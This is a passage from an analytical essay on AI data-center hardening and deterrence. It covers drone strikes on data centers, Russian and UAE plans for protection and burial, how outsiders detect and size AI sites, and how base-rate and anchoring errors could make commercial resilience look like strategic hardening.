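These were wartime attacks, and no government is known to have presented one as enforcement of an AI deterrence regime. Iran struck Gulf countries that host American forces in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that Russia claimed Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site. UNN reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky called the strike on Sasovo a response to similar Russian attacks. Stopping a rival's superintelligence would have been an odd motive for that strike, since Russia trails the United States and China in AI by as much as three to five years, according to a Russian university's estimate that Martin cites.

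Mostly the physical result carries over to MAIM. Once a drone or missile had arrived, generators and fences did very little to reduce *s*, again the probability that an attack stops the work. Attacks that air defenses stopped attract less attention, so the cases overstate how often an attempt succeeds. The cases also don't test the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, where covert sabotage and cyberattacks can stop the work without damaging a building. A distant copy protects less against these attacks if the same software and staff accounts control both sites, because a malicious change could then reach both.

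### What operators have already added

Most of the changes operators have made are modest. Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which it says normally takes months. It now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines and is spreading its cloud over more independent locations in Russia. An operator might make the same changes after a fire left it short of storage racks.

The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* reports that some Russian operators began putting up anti-drone nets after a series of strikes on targets that included Federal Tax Service data centers. The nets protect against a hostile state, but they mainly protect tax records, bank accounts and ordinary online services, so they are not strategic hardening in the sense used here.

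Private companies have limited defenses against aircraft. Peter Judge, an analyst at Uptime Institute, suggested to Stokel-Walker that companies put screens around exposed equipment, use nets or screens to obstruct surveillance from the air, and install radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. Stopping a drone they detect is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, and some newer drones don't transmit the radio signals a jammer would block.

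Olshansky doubts that physical protection is practical in a war zone, because no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit. He prefers spare capacity elsewhere. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox said cloud providers already let customers spread their work over several regions, but that many decline because of the cost and technical difficulty. Seven months after the strikes in the Gulf, Yandex's customers still included companies with no backup on its platform.

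Governments have started to make some decisions for operators. On November 2, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that requires every commercial data center operator in Russia to set aside 10 percent of its capacity. Vedomosti reports that the reserve is for a list of approved services that must stay available during internet shutdowns and attacks on data centers. The decree is already law, but that does not show that operators have set the capacity aside.

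### The UAE's review of its AI campus

The UAE is planning a much more ambitious project with American technology companies, which is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts and was originally designed as a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces published a video that named the first part, Stargate UAE, as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that officials were quietly reconsidering the design. Six people described the review, and four said the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country.

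The possible additions go well beyond what a commercial operator usually buys. They include interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. Some buildings might go underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountains in the north and northeast.

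G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were "subject to continuous review" under the standards expected of critical infrastructure of that scale. It neither confirmed nor denied the changes. The reply is consistent with either a major redesign or a routine engineering check. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a decision or how it would affect the cost.

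Construction is further along than the review and still follows the old plan. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. Two of Reuters' sources expected this phase to continue with some modifications against air attack, and the rest of the project to be spread over several locations. None of the measures that would most alarm a rival, such as burial or a mountain site, appears to have got past planning.

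If the UAE builds what its officials are considering, it will come close to strategic hardening. But the attacker they have in mind is Iran, which has fired missiles at its neighbors and is not known to be competing with them to build superintelligence. Building underground isn't specific to AI either. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the country is also considering it for parts of Dubai's new airport.

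### Russian plans for camouflage and burial

In October, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that divide important data centers into three categories. The highest covers strategic sites where damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, the next covers systems that matter to a region or an industry, and the lowest covers corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt the owner. The ministry recommends making existing sites harder to see from the air and adding several layers of defense. It wants new strategic sites built underground or in bunkers. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* lists camouflage, stronger structures, electronic warfare and drone defenses among the proposals.

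Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, has urged companies to move their data centers underground rather than abroad, and the governor of the Kemerovo region suggested putting them in worked-out open-pit mines and quarries. Very little building seems to have followed so far. Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecommunications company, is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel, according to *Никакие дроны не страшны* (2026), but has announced no dates or specifications.

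Rostelecom's plans have three levels of protection, starting with cheaper measures. The first is a reserve site with copies of the data, the second spreads computing over several distant data centers, and the third, for the most serious threats, puts the data center underground. The choice would depend on the customer's needs, location and budget. Even the simpler levels would be a big change for Russia. A former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that about 80 percent of the country's data centers are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones.

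Underground data centers would remain rare even if these plans succeed. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports a forecast that Russia could build 5 to 10 of them by 2031, with a capacity of 5 to 10 megawatts each. Their combined capacity would be at most 100 megawatts, half of what Stargate UAE planned to open in its first phase.

### What it costs to go underground

Estimates of the cost of building underground vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Bunker builder Larry Hall's price is over $2,000 per square foot, twice that of building above ground. At that rate, an underground concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan block would cost about $200 million, excluding energy, cooling and servers. Hall said a bunker takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for a site above ground.

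UA.News reports a Russian estimate that an underground data center costs 30 to 40 percent more than a conventional one, with the extra money going on waterproofing, ventilation, fire suppression and evacuation systems. The consultancy iKS-Consulting puts the average cost of a conventional data center at 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt. The Russian estimate is much lower than Hall's, but the two may be compatible, because Hall doubles the price of the structure, while the Russian percentage appears to cover the whole facility apart from its servers. If the structure makes up about a third of that total, doubling its price would raise the total by about a third.

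Neither estimate was made for a frontier training cluster. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such sites are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, and construction costs alone don't explain the difficulty. At Hall's prices, burying a campus with 2 million square feet of buildings would add about $2 billion, or 7 percent of the $30 billion planned for Stargate UAE. A government that considered the project vital could probably pay this, though a very large excavation might well cost more per square foot than a small one.

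Heat is a harder problem because almost all the electricity a server uses ends up as heat. Water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius can carry away about 42 megajoules per cubic meter. A 10-megawatt bunker therefore needs about a quarter of a cubic meter of water a second through its cooling system, while a 1-gigawatt cluster needs about 24, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water can be reused, but the pumps and pipes must sustain that flow continuously. Packing the chips closely saves floor space without reducing the heat. Vogt and Kollars put an AI rack at over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary one.

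Delay could cost more than the digging. A developer that waited a year would lose nearly $5 billion in value, based on the earlier calculation for Microsoft's Atlanta site. If it ordered the chips later instead, it would fall a year behind its competitors. A bank that wants a small vault for its records can accept a three-year wait more easily than a company trying to train the next model first.

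Even a buried cluster has to release its heat at the surface and usually needs outside power, so some of the equipment it depends on would remain exposed. Its chips might survive an attack that stopped the training run, much as Yandex says its supercomputers survived the shutdown of the buildings around them.

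## Which features can outsiders see, and which separate commercial from strategic protection?

A large training cluster's heat makes it hard to bury and easy to find, because the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Such a site can fit into 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers (refrigeration machines). Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

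Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits inside a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Frontier training clusters use hundreds of megawatts, so a rival would rarely overlook one. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

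### What pictures and documents reveal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists buildings, roads, vehicles, fences and entrances as visible in high-resolution satellite images. The inside of a finished building isn't visible. An analyst could count the generators outside a server hall but couldn't tell from the images how thick its walls are or whether anyone has copied the model to another site. Until the roof goes on, the foundations can show how many rows of racks the owner has planned, and unusually heavy concrete would presumably be visible too.

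Infrared satellites can measure a data center's temperature. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which might be enough to pick out the equipment that releases the heat. An analyst could then judge whether the servers are running, but not easily what they are running, because training a model and serving chatbot users would warm the roof in much the same way.

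Building records can be more precise. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. An analyst can learn from the application how many generators there are and the power of each, and often the owner's name and the layout of the buildings. But owners don't always keep to their permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its Memphis site, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in April 2025. An American regulator would probably attribute the extra 20 to haste, while a foreign analyst who was already suspicious might think xAI was hiding a power plant.

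Utilities sometimes disclose how much power a customer buys. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that Colossus was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more. A state with access to a utility's records could also search them for the steady, round-the-clock demand typical of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power in the same pattern. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

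Procurement records cover things that photographs miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could help expose a hidden site. Procurement records might also be the best evidence of strategic hardening, since an order for a jamming system indicates strategic protection much more specifically than anything visible on a roof. But a government would presumably not publish such an order for a secret project.

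Company documents are often informative but occasionally wrong. The developer Crusoe's 2024 report on its environmental and social impact gives the power capacity and number of chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. In the UAE, Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but thinks the announcement was optimistic or timed to impress.

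### How Epoch AI measures a data center

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines all these sources in a public database that now covers 96 AI data centers. Its researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for newly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

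Outsiders recognize a modern AI data center by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can have the same shape and size, but it doesn't need all that equipment.

The researchers then estimate the site's power from its cooling. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives these towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit states almost exactly the same capacity. The towers also remove heat from power equipment and lighting, so the servers use less than this. Epoch assumes a Google site draws at most 1.2 times as much power as its servers, which puts the Omaha servers between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

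To estimate computing capacity, the researchers need to know which chips a site contains. If nobody has disclosed this, they assume it has the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. They then calculate the number of chips by dividing the servers' power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the other equipment.

Epoch acknowledges that, judging by the equipment's specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what its model predicts. In practice, Epoch thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 500 megawatts probably draws between 360 and 700. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using some of the same data it checks the model against.

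Misidentified equipment can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings pose the opposite problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Where possible, Epoch checks one source against another. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts and settled on 147.

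Epoch estimates that the database covers only 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The researchers sometimes don't know who uses a site, even one they have measured well, because AI companies often rent computing under secret contracts.

Epoch's main estimates cover power, computing capacity, cost and construction dates, but not protection. Backup generators are the closest feature to protection that its researchers look for, and they use them to identify data centers because ordinary ones have them. Finding generators therefore does little to show that a data center is unusual. Epoch does find that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, which a rival would worry about most.

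### How much the United States and China disclose

Epoch's sources are much richer for the United States, where many local governments put permits online and companies talk to investors, grid operators and the press. Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch covered earlier in 2026 were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so its size requirement doesn't explain the low number. Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, though many probably have nothing to do with AI.

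Outsiders can sometimes get a fairly detailed picture of a data center even in a secretive country like China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so spinning fans leave colored smudges in the images. The researchers took these smudges, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside as signs that a building was running. They learned from a local government notice that another building had passed its completion checks. They put the campus at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, although the chip count depends partly on assumptions about which Huawei chips are inside and how full the racks are.

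Chinese procurement records can show what hardware an institution is buying and for what purpose. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, lists purchases of restricted American hardware by universities and research institutions. One contract lists the networking equipment and servers for a hospital platform at Peking University and gives the purpose as medical AI. Bloomberg's reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to find plans for over 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. An earlier C4ADS investigation (2026) found that China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang runs at least four data centers and that its customers include organizations designated as military or intelligence agencies.

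These documents mostly concern universities, local governments and state-owned companies, which must announce their purchases. A private laboratory can disclose less. Bloomberg has described a data center of about 1 gigawatt that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, plans in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that this information comes from unnamed people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek.

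The imbalance probably matters more for judging a site's purpose than for finding it. A Chinese analyst who sees a row of generators in Texas can often look up the permit and learn that they are standard backup. An American analyst who sees a similar row in Inner Mongolia may have no such document and have to compare the site with others. Intelligence agencies on both sides have sources that researchers lack, so each government may know more than public evidence shows.

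### Ten features compared

The table covers ten features that an outside observer might take as indicators. The last column gives the author's judgments, because nobody has published counts of how often each feature occurs at commercial and at strategic sites.

| Feature | Commercial reason | Strategic reason | How outsiders see it | How well it discriminates (author's judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
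| Backup generators | Keep servers on during a grid failure | Keep working after sabotage of the grid | Satellite images, air-quality permits | Hardly at all, because most data centers have them |
| On-site generation | Open sooner than the grid connection allows | Avoid depending on an exposed grid | Turbines and exhaust stacks in images, permits | Poorly |
| Guards and fences | Deter theft, trespass and terrorism | Keep saboteurs out | Perimeters and entrances in images, contracts | Poorly, unless the guards are soldiers |
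| Remote siting | Cheap land and power | Make the site easier to guard | Images, land records | Poorly |
| Several linked sites | More power than one place can supply, continuous service | Continue after losing one site | Buildings in images, links mostly from company statements | Poorly, unless the owner keeps an expensive cluster idle as a spare |
| Defenses against drones | Protect property in or near a war | Stop a rival's attack on the project | Nets and screens in images, sensors and jammers much less often | Poorly in a war zone, moderately elsewhere |
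| Blast-resistant walls | Limit damage from a car bomb or an industrial explosion | Survive a missile or drone | Images during construction, building permits, tenders | Moderately if they enclose the whole site, poorly for doors and windows |
| Burial | Reuse a mine or bunker, protect irreplaceable records | Survive an air attack | Excavation, tunnel entrances, heat outlets | Poorly for a small vault, well for a new and very large training cluster |
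| Air defense | Almost none that a company could act on alone | Shoot down attackers | Launchers and radars in images, unless someone hides them | Well as a sign that a state fears attack, poorly as a sign of why |
| Secrecy about the operator | Protect business deals, avoid local protests | Conceal a target | Missing names in permits and filings | Poorly |

A few of these ratings depend heavily on the surroundings. Jones reports that some operators already patrol with camera drones and autonomous vehicles, so equipment that looks military from above may belong to an ordinary security contractor. An air-defense battery near a data center could be protecting the port next door. The strikes of 2026 gave any owner within range of Iranian, Russian or Ukrainian drones a reason to put up nets, whatever its servers do, so nets there are much weaker evidence of strategic protection than nets in Iowa.

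Whether a data center has on-site generation also depends on the local grid, because developers mostly build it to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) finds that American developers are adding it faster than those in most other major economies. An analyst who counted every turbine as hardening would therefore find more hardening wherever grid connections were slow.

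### Why combinations tell more

Remote siting, on-site generation and secrecy often occur together at commercial sites because they follow from the same business decision. A developer that needs a gigawatt quickly may choose empty land near a gas pipeline, build its own turbines, and keep its name out of the permits until it has bought the neighboring plots. An observer who counts these features as three separate warnings would overstate the evidence for strategic protection, since secrecy adds little once the other two are accounted for.

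Some combinations of features have no single innocent explanation. Suppose an owner in a peaceful country builds a new underground hall for its training chips, encloses the cooling equipment in heavy concrete, keeps a second cluster idle elsewhere, and has air-defense missiles at the gate. Preparation to survive an attack would explain all four. Each could also have its own innocent explanation, but it would be odd for a company to be short of land, afraid of industrial explosions, unable to use a cluster it had paid for, and next door to a military base all at once.

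The equipment an owner leaves exposed also helps separate commercial from strategic protection. Brookings notes that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can stop a large cluster, so a state preparing for attack would have to protect all of them. A commercial owner protects only against the risks it expects to pay for. A site with mantraps, biometric readers and reinforced doors but with its chillers in the open was probably built to keep out thieves. Unfinished or incompetent hardening would look similar, so exposed equipment suggests commercial protection but doesn't prove it. Brookings also doubts that expensive hardening would reliably withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones, so even an owner that fears attack has a reason to leave the hardening incomplete.

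Burial needs the most careful interpretation because it looks military, but businesses also use it. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers*, a trade article, lists a former nuclear bunker in Britain, Mount10's "Swiss Fort Knox", and mountain vaults that hold the collections of the National Library of Norway. Records like these may be impossible to replace and take little power to store, and the owner can often move into an existing underground space.

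Lefdal, a data center in a former Norwegian mine, is a better counterexample to treating burial as a sign of strategic protection. The company openly markets it to customers as a high-performance computing site. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes a single way in and out, with the hardware about 700 meters inside a mountain that protects it from electromagnetic pulses. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Data Centers* reports that the operator raised the available power from 20 to 80 megawatts and decided to put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain. An analyst looking for strategic hardening would find most of the expected features at this commercial site.

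A very large training cluster would be harder to house underground and would gain less from the protection. The largest AI data center that Epoch knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, or 13 times Lefdal's capacity. Few mines could hold a cluster that size, so the owner would need a huge new excavation and would wait years for it while competitors trained above ground. A burned archive may be gone forever, but a training run can restart from a checkpoint somewhere else, and the chips can usually be replaced. A company would struggle to justify the cost to its shareholders, though a government might not have to. Such a cluster under a mountain far from any war would therefore be good reason to suspect strategic hardening.

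Outsiders may find it easier to detect the excavation than to determine its purpose. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, and the heat that a buried cluster releases at the surface could also reveal it.

### Defenses against the theft of a model

Security against spies is the hardest feature to classify, because a company and a state may want the same thing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels for protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, level 3 as a defense against cybercrime syndicates or disloyal employees, and level 5 as a defense for a target that a state's hackers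 have prioritized.

The higher levels require more than a good firewall. The report identifies 38 ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn level 5 into a standard for data centers. It defines level 5 as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, which have state-level resources and expertise years ahead of anything public.

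A level 5 data center would therefore be designed to protect against a hostile state, but defending a model against theft is still not strategic hardening. A company would want these protections to safeguard its investment, though a government might also want them because it considers the model a military secret.

Protection against theft also makes some kinds of sabotage harder. A hacker who can't get in to copy the weights probably can't get in to corrupt them either, and a guard who searches employees for hard drives may find a device meant to damage the servers. These measures would weaken the threat from a rival that relied on covert sabotage, but the rival would be wrong to infer that the owner adopted them for that purpose.

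The two purposes call for different numbers of copies of the weights. Each extra copy gives a thief another target, so an owner worried about theft wants few. The speaker in *Security* says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, and expects them to increasingly keep weights only inside data centers. An owner worried about sabotage wants copies in several places, with spare chips ready to run them. A heavily guarded site with a single well-protected copy therefore fits a fear of theft better than a fear of sabotage. But satellite images can't show how many copies exist, and an owner could address both worries with a few encrypted backups.

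Secrecy would extend beyond the weights to research ideas, such as a better way to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to these ideas and finds 44 ways to steal them. Some can be explained in a short conversation or seen on a screen, so a company that took the risk seriously would restrict visitors and tell its staff to say very little. Outside observers would then lose some of the evidence that could have shown the site was commercial.

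### Surviving an attack and seeking dominance

Whether a site can withstand attack is a separate question from whether it serves a bid for AI dominance, but observers could easily confuse the two. The Swiss Fort Knox bunker could probably withstand a lot, but nobody expects an archive to produce superintelligence. Microsoft's Atlanta site probably trains models for OpenAI, yet it has no backup generators for its main chips. A state that judged ambition by protection would scrutinize the Swiss bunker more closely than the Atlanta site.

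Most of the ten features in the table bear only on survival. The first evidence about dominance is a building's size and whether it is for AI at all, and researchers disagree about how much of this satellites can show. Scher and Thiergart think satellite information is unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch is more confident, at least about recent sites. It concluded that two zones at Horinger had enough cooling for AI and a third did not. Epoch's case is stronger where chips are packed closely and need unusual amounts of cooling, but Amazon's standard buildings show that judging by cooling can miss AI data centers.

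Even a confirmed AI site may have a harmless use. Epoch's definition includes data centers that companies use to experiment on models, train them or serve them to customers. A remote location is a slight clue that a site is used for training, which Brookings notes depends much less on location than answering users does. But an owner can switch the same chips between jobs without changing anything outside the building. The MAIM proposal acknowledges this difficulty and asks states to avoid attacking data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". AI Frontiers doubts that either the United States or China would make that distinction accurately and in time.

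Size gives a rough idea of what a project could achieve. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first Memphis site. If Huawei moved the entire campus underground, it would be much harder to attack, but its capacity would be no closer to that of Colossus 2. However, AI Frontiers warns against relying too heavily on chips and buildings, and gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors. Better algorithms, which satellite images can't show, had made up part of the difference.

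## How could ordinary protection produce a false alarm?

An analyst who finds blast-resistant walls at a data center can't tell from the walls alone whether the site is strategically hardened. The analyst also needs to know how many data centers are strategically hardened and how many ordinary ones have the same walls. The *base rate* is the share of all comparable sites that are strategically hardened. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common a feature is at strategic sites than at commercial ones. Nobody has published either figure for data centers, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

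### An invented country with 1,000 data centers

Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers, of which 5 are strategic and 995 are commercial. Before looking at any of them, an analyst should give each a 0.5 percent chance of being strategic. If 95 percent of the strategic sites and 90 percent of the commercial ones have backup generators, finding generators at a site raises that chance only to about 0.53 percent.

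Blast-resistant or buried construction is more informative. If 40 percent of strategic sites and 1 percent of commercial ones have it, 2 strategic sites and about 10 commercial ones do, so a site with this construction has about a 17 percent chance of being strategic. Suppose drone strikes then persuade more owners to build this way, until 10 percent of commercial sites have it. There are now about 100 such commercial sites and still only 2 strategic ones, so the chance falls to about 2 percent.

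| What the analyst sees (invented figures) | Strategic sites with it | Commercial sites with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the site is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5% |
| Blast-resistant or buried construction, before the strikes | 40% | 1% | 40 | 17% |
| The same construction, after the strikes | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2% |

The odds after seeing a feature are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A ratio of 40 raises them to 40 to 199, a probability of 17 percent, and a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 199, a probability of 2 percent.

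Even when a feature is 40 times as common at strategic sites, five out of six sites that have it can be commercial. People often miss this because they ignore the base rate. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for the CIA on how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. One chapter, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, describes an experiment about an American pilot in the Vietnam War who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies jets correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese.

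The probability that the jet was Cambodian is 41 percent, though many people conclude that it is 80 percent. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian, so only 12 of the 29 reports of a Cambodian jet would be correct.

Data-center analysts have a harder problem because nobody knows the base rate. If the invented country had 1 strategic site instead of 5, and 1 percent of its commercial sites used buried construction as before, a buried site would have a 4 percent chance of being strategic. With 50 strategic sites, the chance would be 68 percent. Two analysts could therefore agree about every photograph and still disagree about whether a site is strategic. Their estimates also depend on which sites they consider comparable. An analyst who counts only large AI training clusters may start from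 a higher base rate than one who counts every data center.

### Relying on an old figure

An analyst who learned the subject before the drone strikes might still believe that 1 percent of commercial sites have blast-resistant or buried construction. Even with clear photographs and correct arithmetic, that outdated figure would lead the analyst to report a 17 percent chance when the right answer is 2 percent.

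An analyst who knew that the country had only 5 strategic sites could catch the mistake by adding up the estimates. If each of the roughly 100 sites with this construction had a 17 percent chance of being strategic, about 17 of them would be, more than three times the actual total. But a real analyst wouldn't know the total, and after seeing the number of fortified sites rise from 12 to about 100, might decide that the rival had begun a hardening program.

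In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a paper on how governments misjudge one another's intentions, Jervis (1968) argues that governments tend to see other states' behavior as more centralized and coordinated than it is. If ninety companies separately bought thicker walls after reading about the same drone strikes, a foreign government could therefore mistake their purchases for a single national plan.

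Even an analyst who knew that the figure had risen might not raise it enough. People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members are in Africa. Those who were told to start from 10 percent answered 25 percent on average, while those who were told to start from 65 percent answered 45 percent. Analysts who take over a subject can anchor on their predecessor's estimates in the same way. If one of them raised the share of fortified commercial sites from 1 percent to 3 percent when it was really 10 percent, the estimate for each fortified site would be about 6 percent, still three times too high.

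Correction could also be slow because commercial practice changes one building at a time. Jervis suggests that people keep an established belief more easily when contrary information comes bit by bit, because they can dismiss each piece or treat it as an exception. A survey showing that a tenth of all owners had changed their designs would be harder to dismiss, but it would probably appear in a trade magazine. Another writer, introducing Heuer's book, complains that analysts too often fit new information into their existing model instead of using it to question the model's premises. The writer links the resulting harm to an intelligence agency's purpose of acquiring critical information available only by covert means. Such an agency might well pay more attention to a secret photograph of one bunker than to a published survey of a thousand ordinary buildings.

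### Counting one cause five times

Suppose an uptime standard requires generators, large fuel tanks, duplicate transformers, duplicate switchgear and spare chillers. In the invented country, 80 percent of strategic sites and 40 percent of commercial ones follow the standard. Sites that follow it have all five features, and the rest have none.

Generators are then twice as common at strategic sites as at commercial ones, so their likelihood ratio is 2. The ratio for all five features together is also 2, because an analyst who has seen the generators can predict the other four. Four strategic sites and 398 commercial ones have all five features, so a site with all five has about a 1 percent chance of being strategic.

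An analyst who doesn't know about the standard might treat the five features as independent clues and multiply together a factor of 2 for each, getting a ratio of 32 and an answer of about 14 percent. That calculation implies that only about 10 commercial sites would have all five features by coincidence, but 398 have them by design.

Real features would usually overlap only partly, so the correct ratio for five of them might fall somewhere between 2 and 32. An analyst can't tell where in that range it falls without knowing why owners install the features.

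A checklist may not help. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, discuss a method in which analysts tally the data consistent with each hypothesis. One of their objections is that the method leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. All five features are consistent with both commercial resilience and strategic hardening, so the tally would be five each, even though the commercial explanation is about 100 times as likely.

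The two mistakes would produce a much larger error together. Suppose a site has buried construction and all five standard features, and burial is unrelated to the standard. An analyst who used the old commercial figure for burial and counted the standard five times would report an 87 percent chance that the site was strategic, when the correct figure would be about 4 percent.

### Seeing what one expects to see

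An analyst with no opinion about the rival could make these mistakes, but most analysts would have one. Jervis argues that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they hold the belief confidently. He cites an experiment in which people looked briefly at playing cards, some with the wrong color for their suit. They took longer to recognize the odd cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. A row of generators is at least as ambiguous as those cards, so an analyst's beliefs about the rival could affect how they interpret it.

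Training can have a similar effect. In another experiment Jervis cites, advanced police-administration students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He warns that this doesn't show which group was more accurate. An analyst who has spent years studying weapons plants might likewise notice signs of hardening that an electrical engineer would miss, but might also mistake ordinary backup equipment for hardening when the engineer would recognize it.

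Jervis thinks it can be rational to read evidence in the light of existing beliefs. If someone has good reason to think a rival is aggressive, it is logical to be suspicious of what the rival builds. In the invented country, this would mean starting from a higher base rate. He notes that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each fitted ambiguous Nazi actions into their own theories, and that Churchill was right mainly because his theory was better.

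An analyst may count the same suspicion twice. An analyst who starts by believing that 50 of the 1,000 sites are strategic will give a buried site a 68 percent chance of being strategic. If the analyst then cites that figure as proof that the rival is hardening its data centers, most of the supposed proof is the original belief. Jervis warns that many events give a theory less independent support than its holder realizes.

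People also forget that evidence for their theory may fit another one equally well. In 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But the Germans were on their way to invade Norway, which required the same course at first. Similarly, an AI company preparing for a power cut and one preparing for sabotage could order the same equipment for a long time before their purchases differed.

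Jervis thinks statesmen more often imagine hostile plans than overlook real ones, partly because they feel they are "playing it safe" and partly because some officials consider it their job to be suspicious. A defense planner who assumes the worst about a data center can usually justify it as caution. But a planner who thinks only about being caught unprepared may overlook the risk that a mistaken assumption could provoke the rival.

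### Why each side thinks its own defenses look harmless

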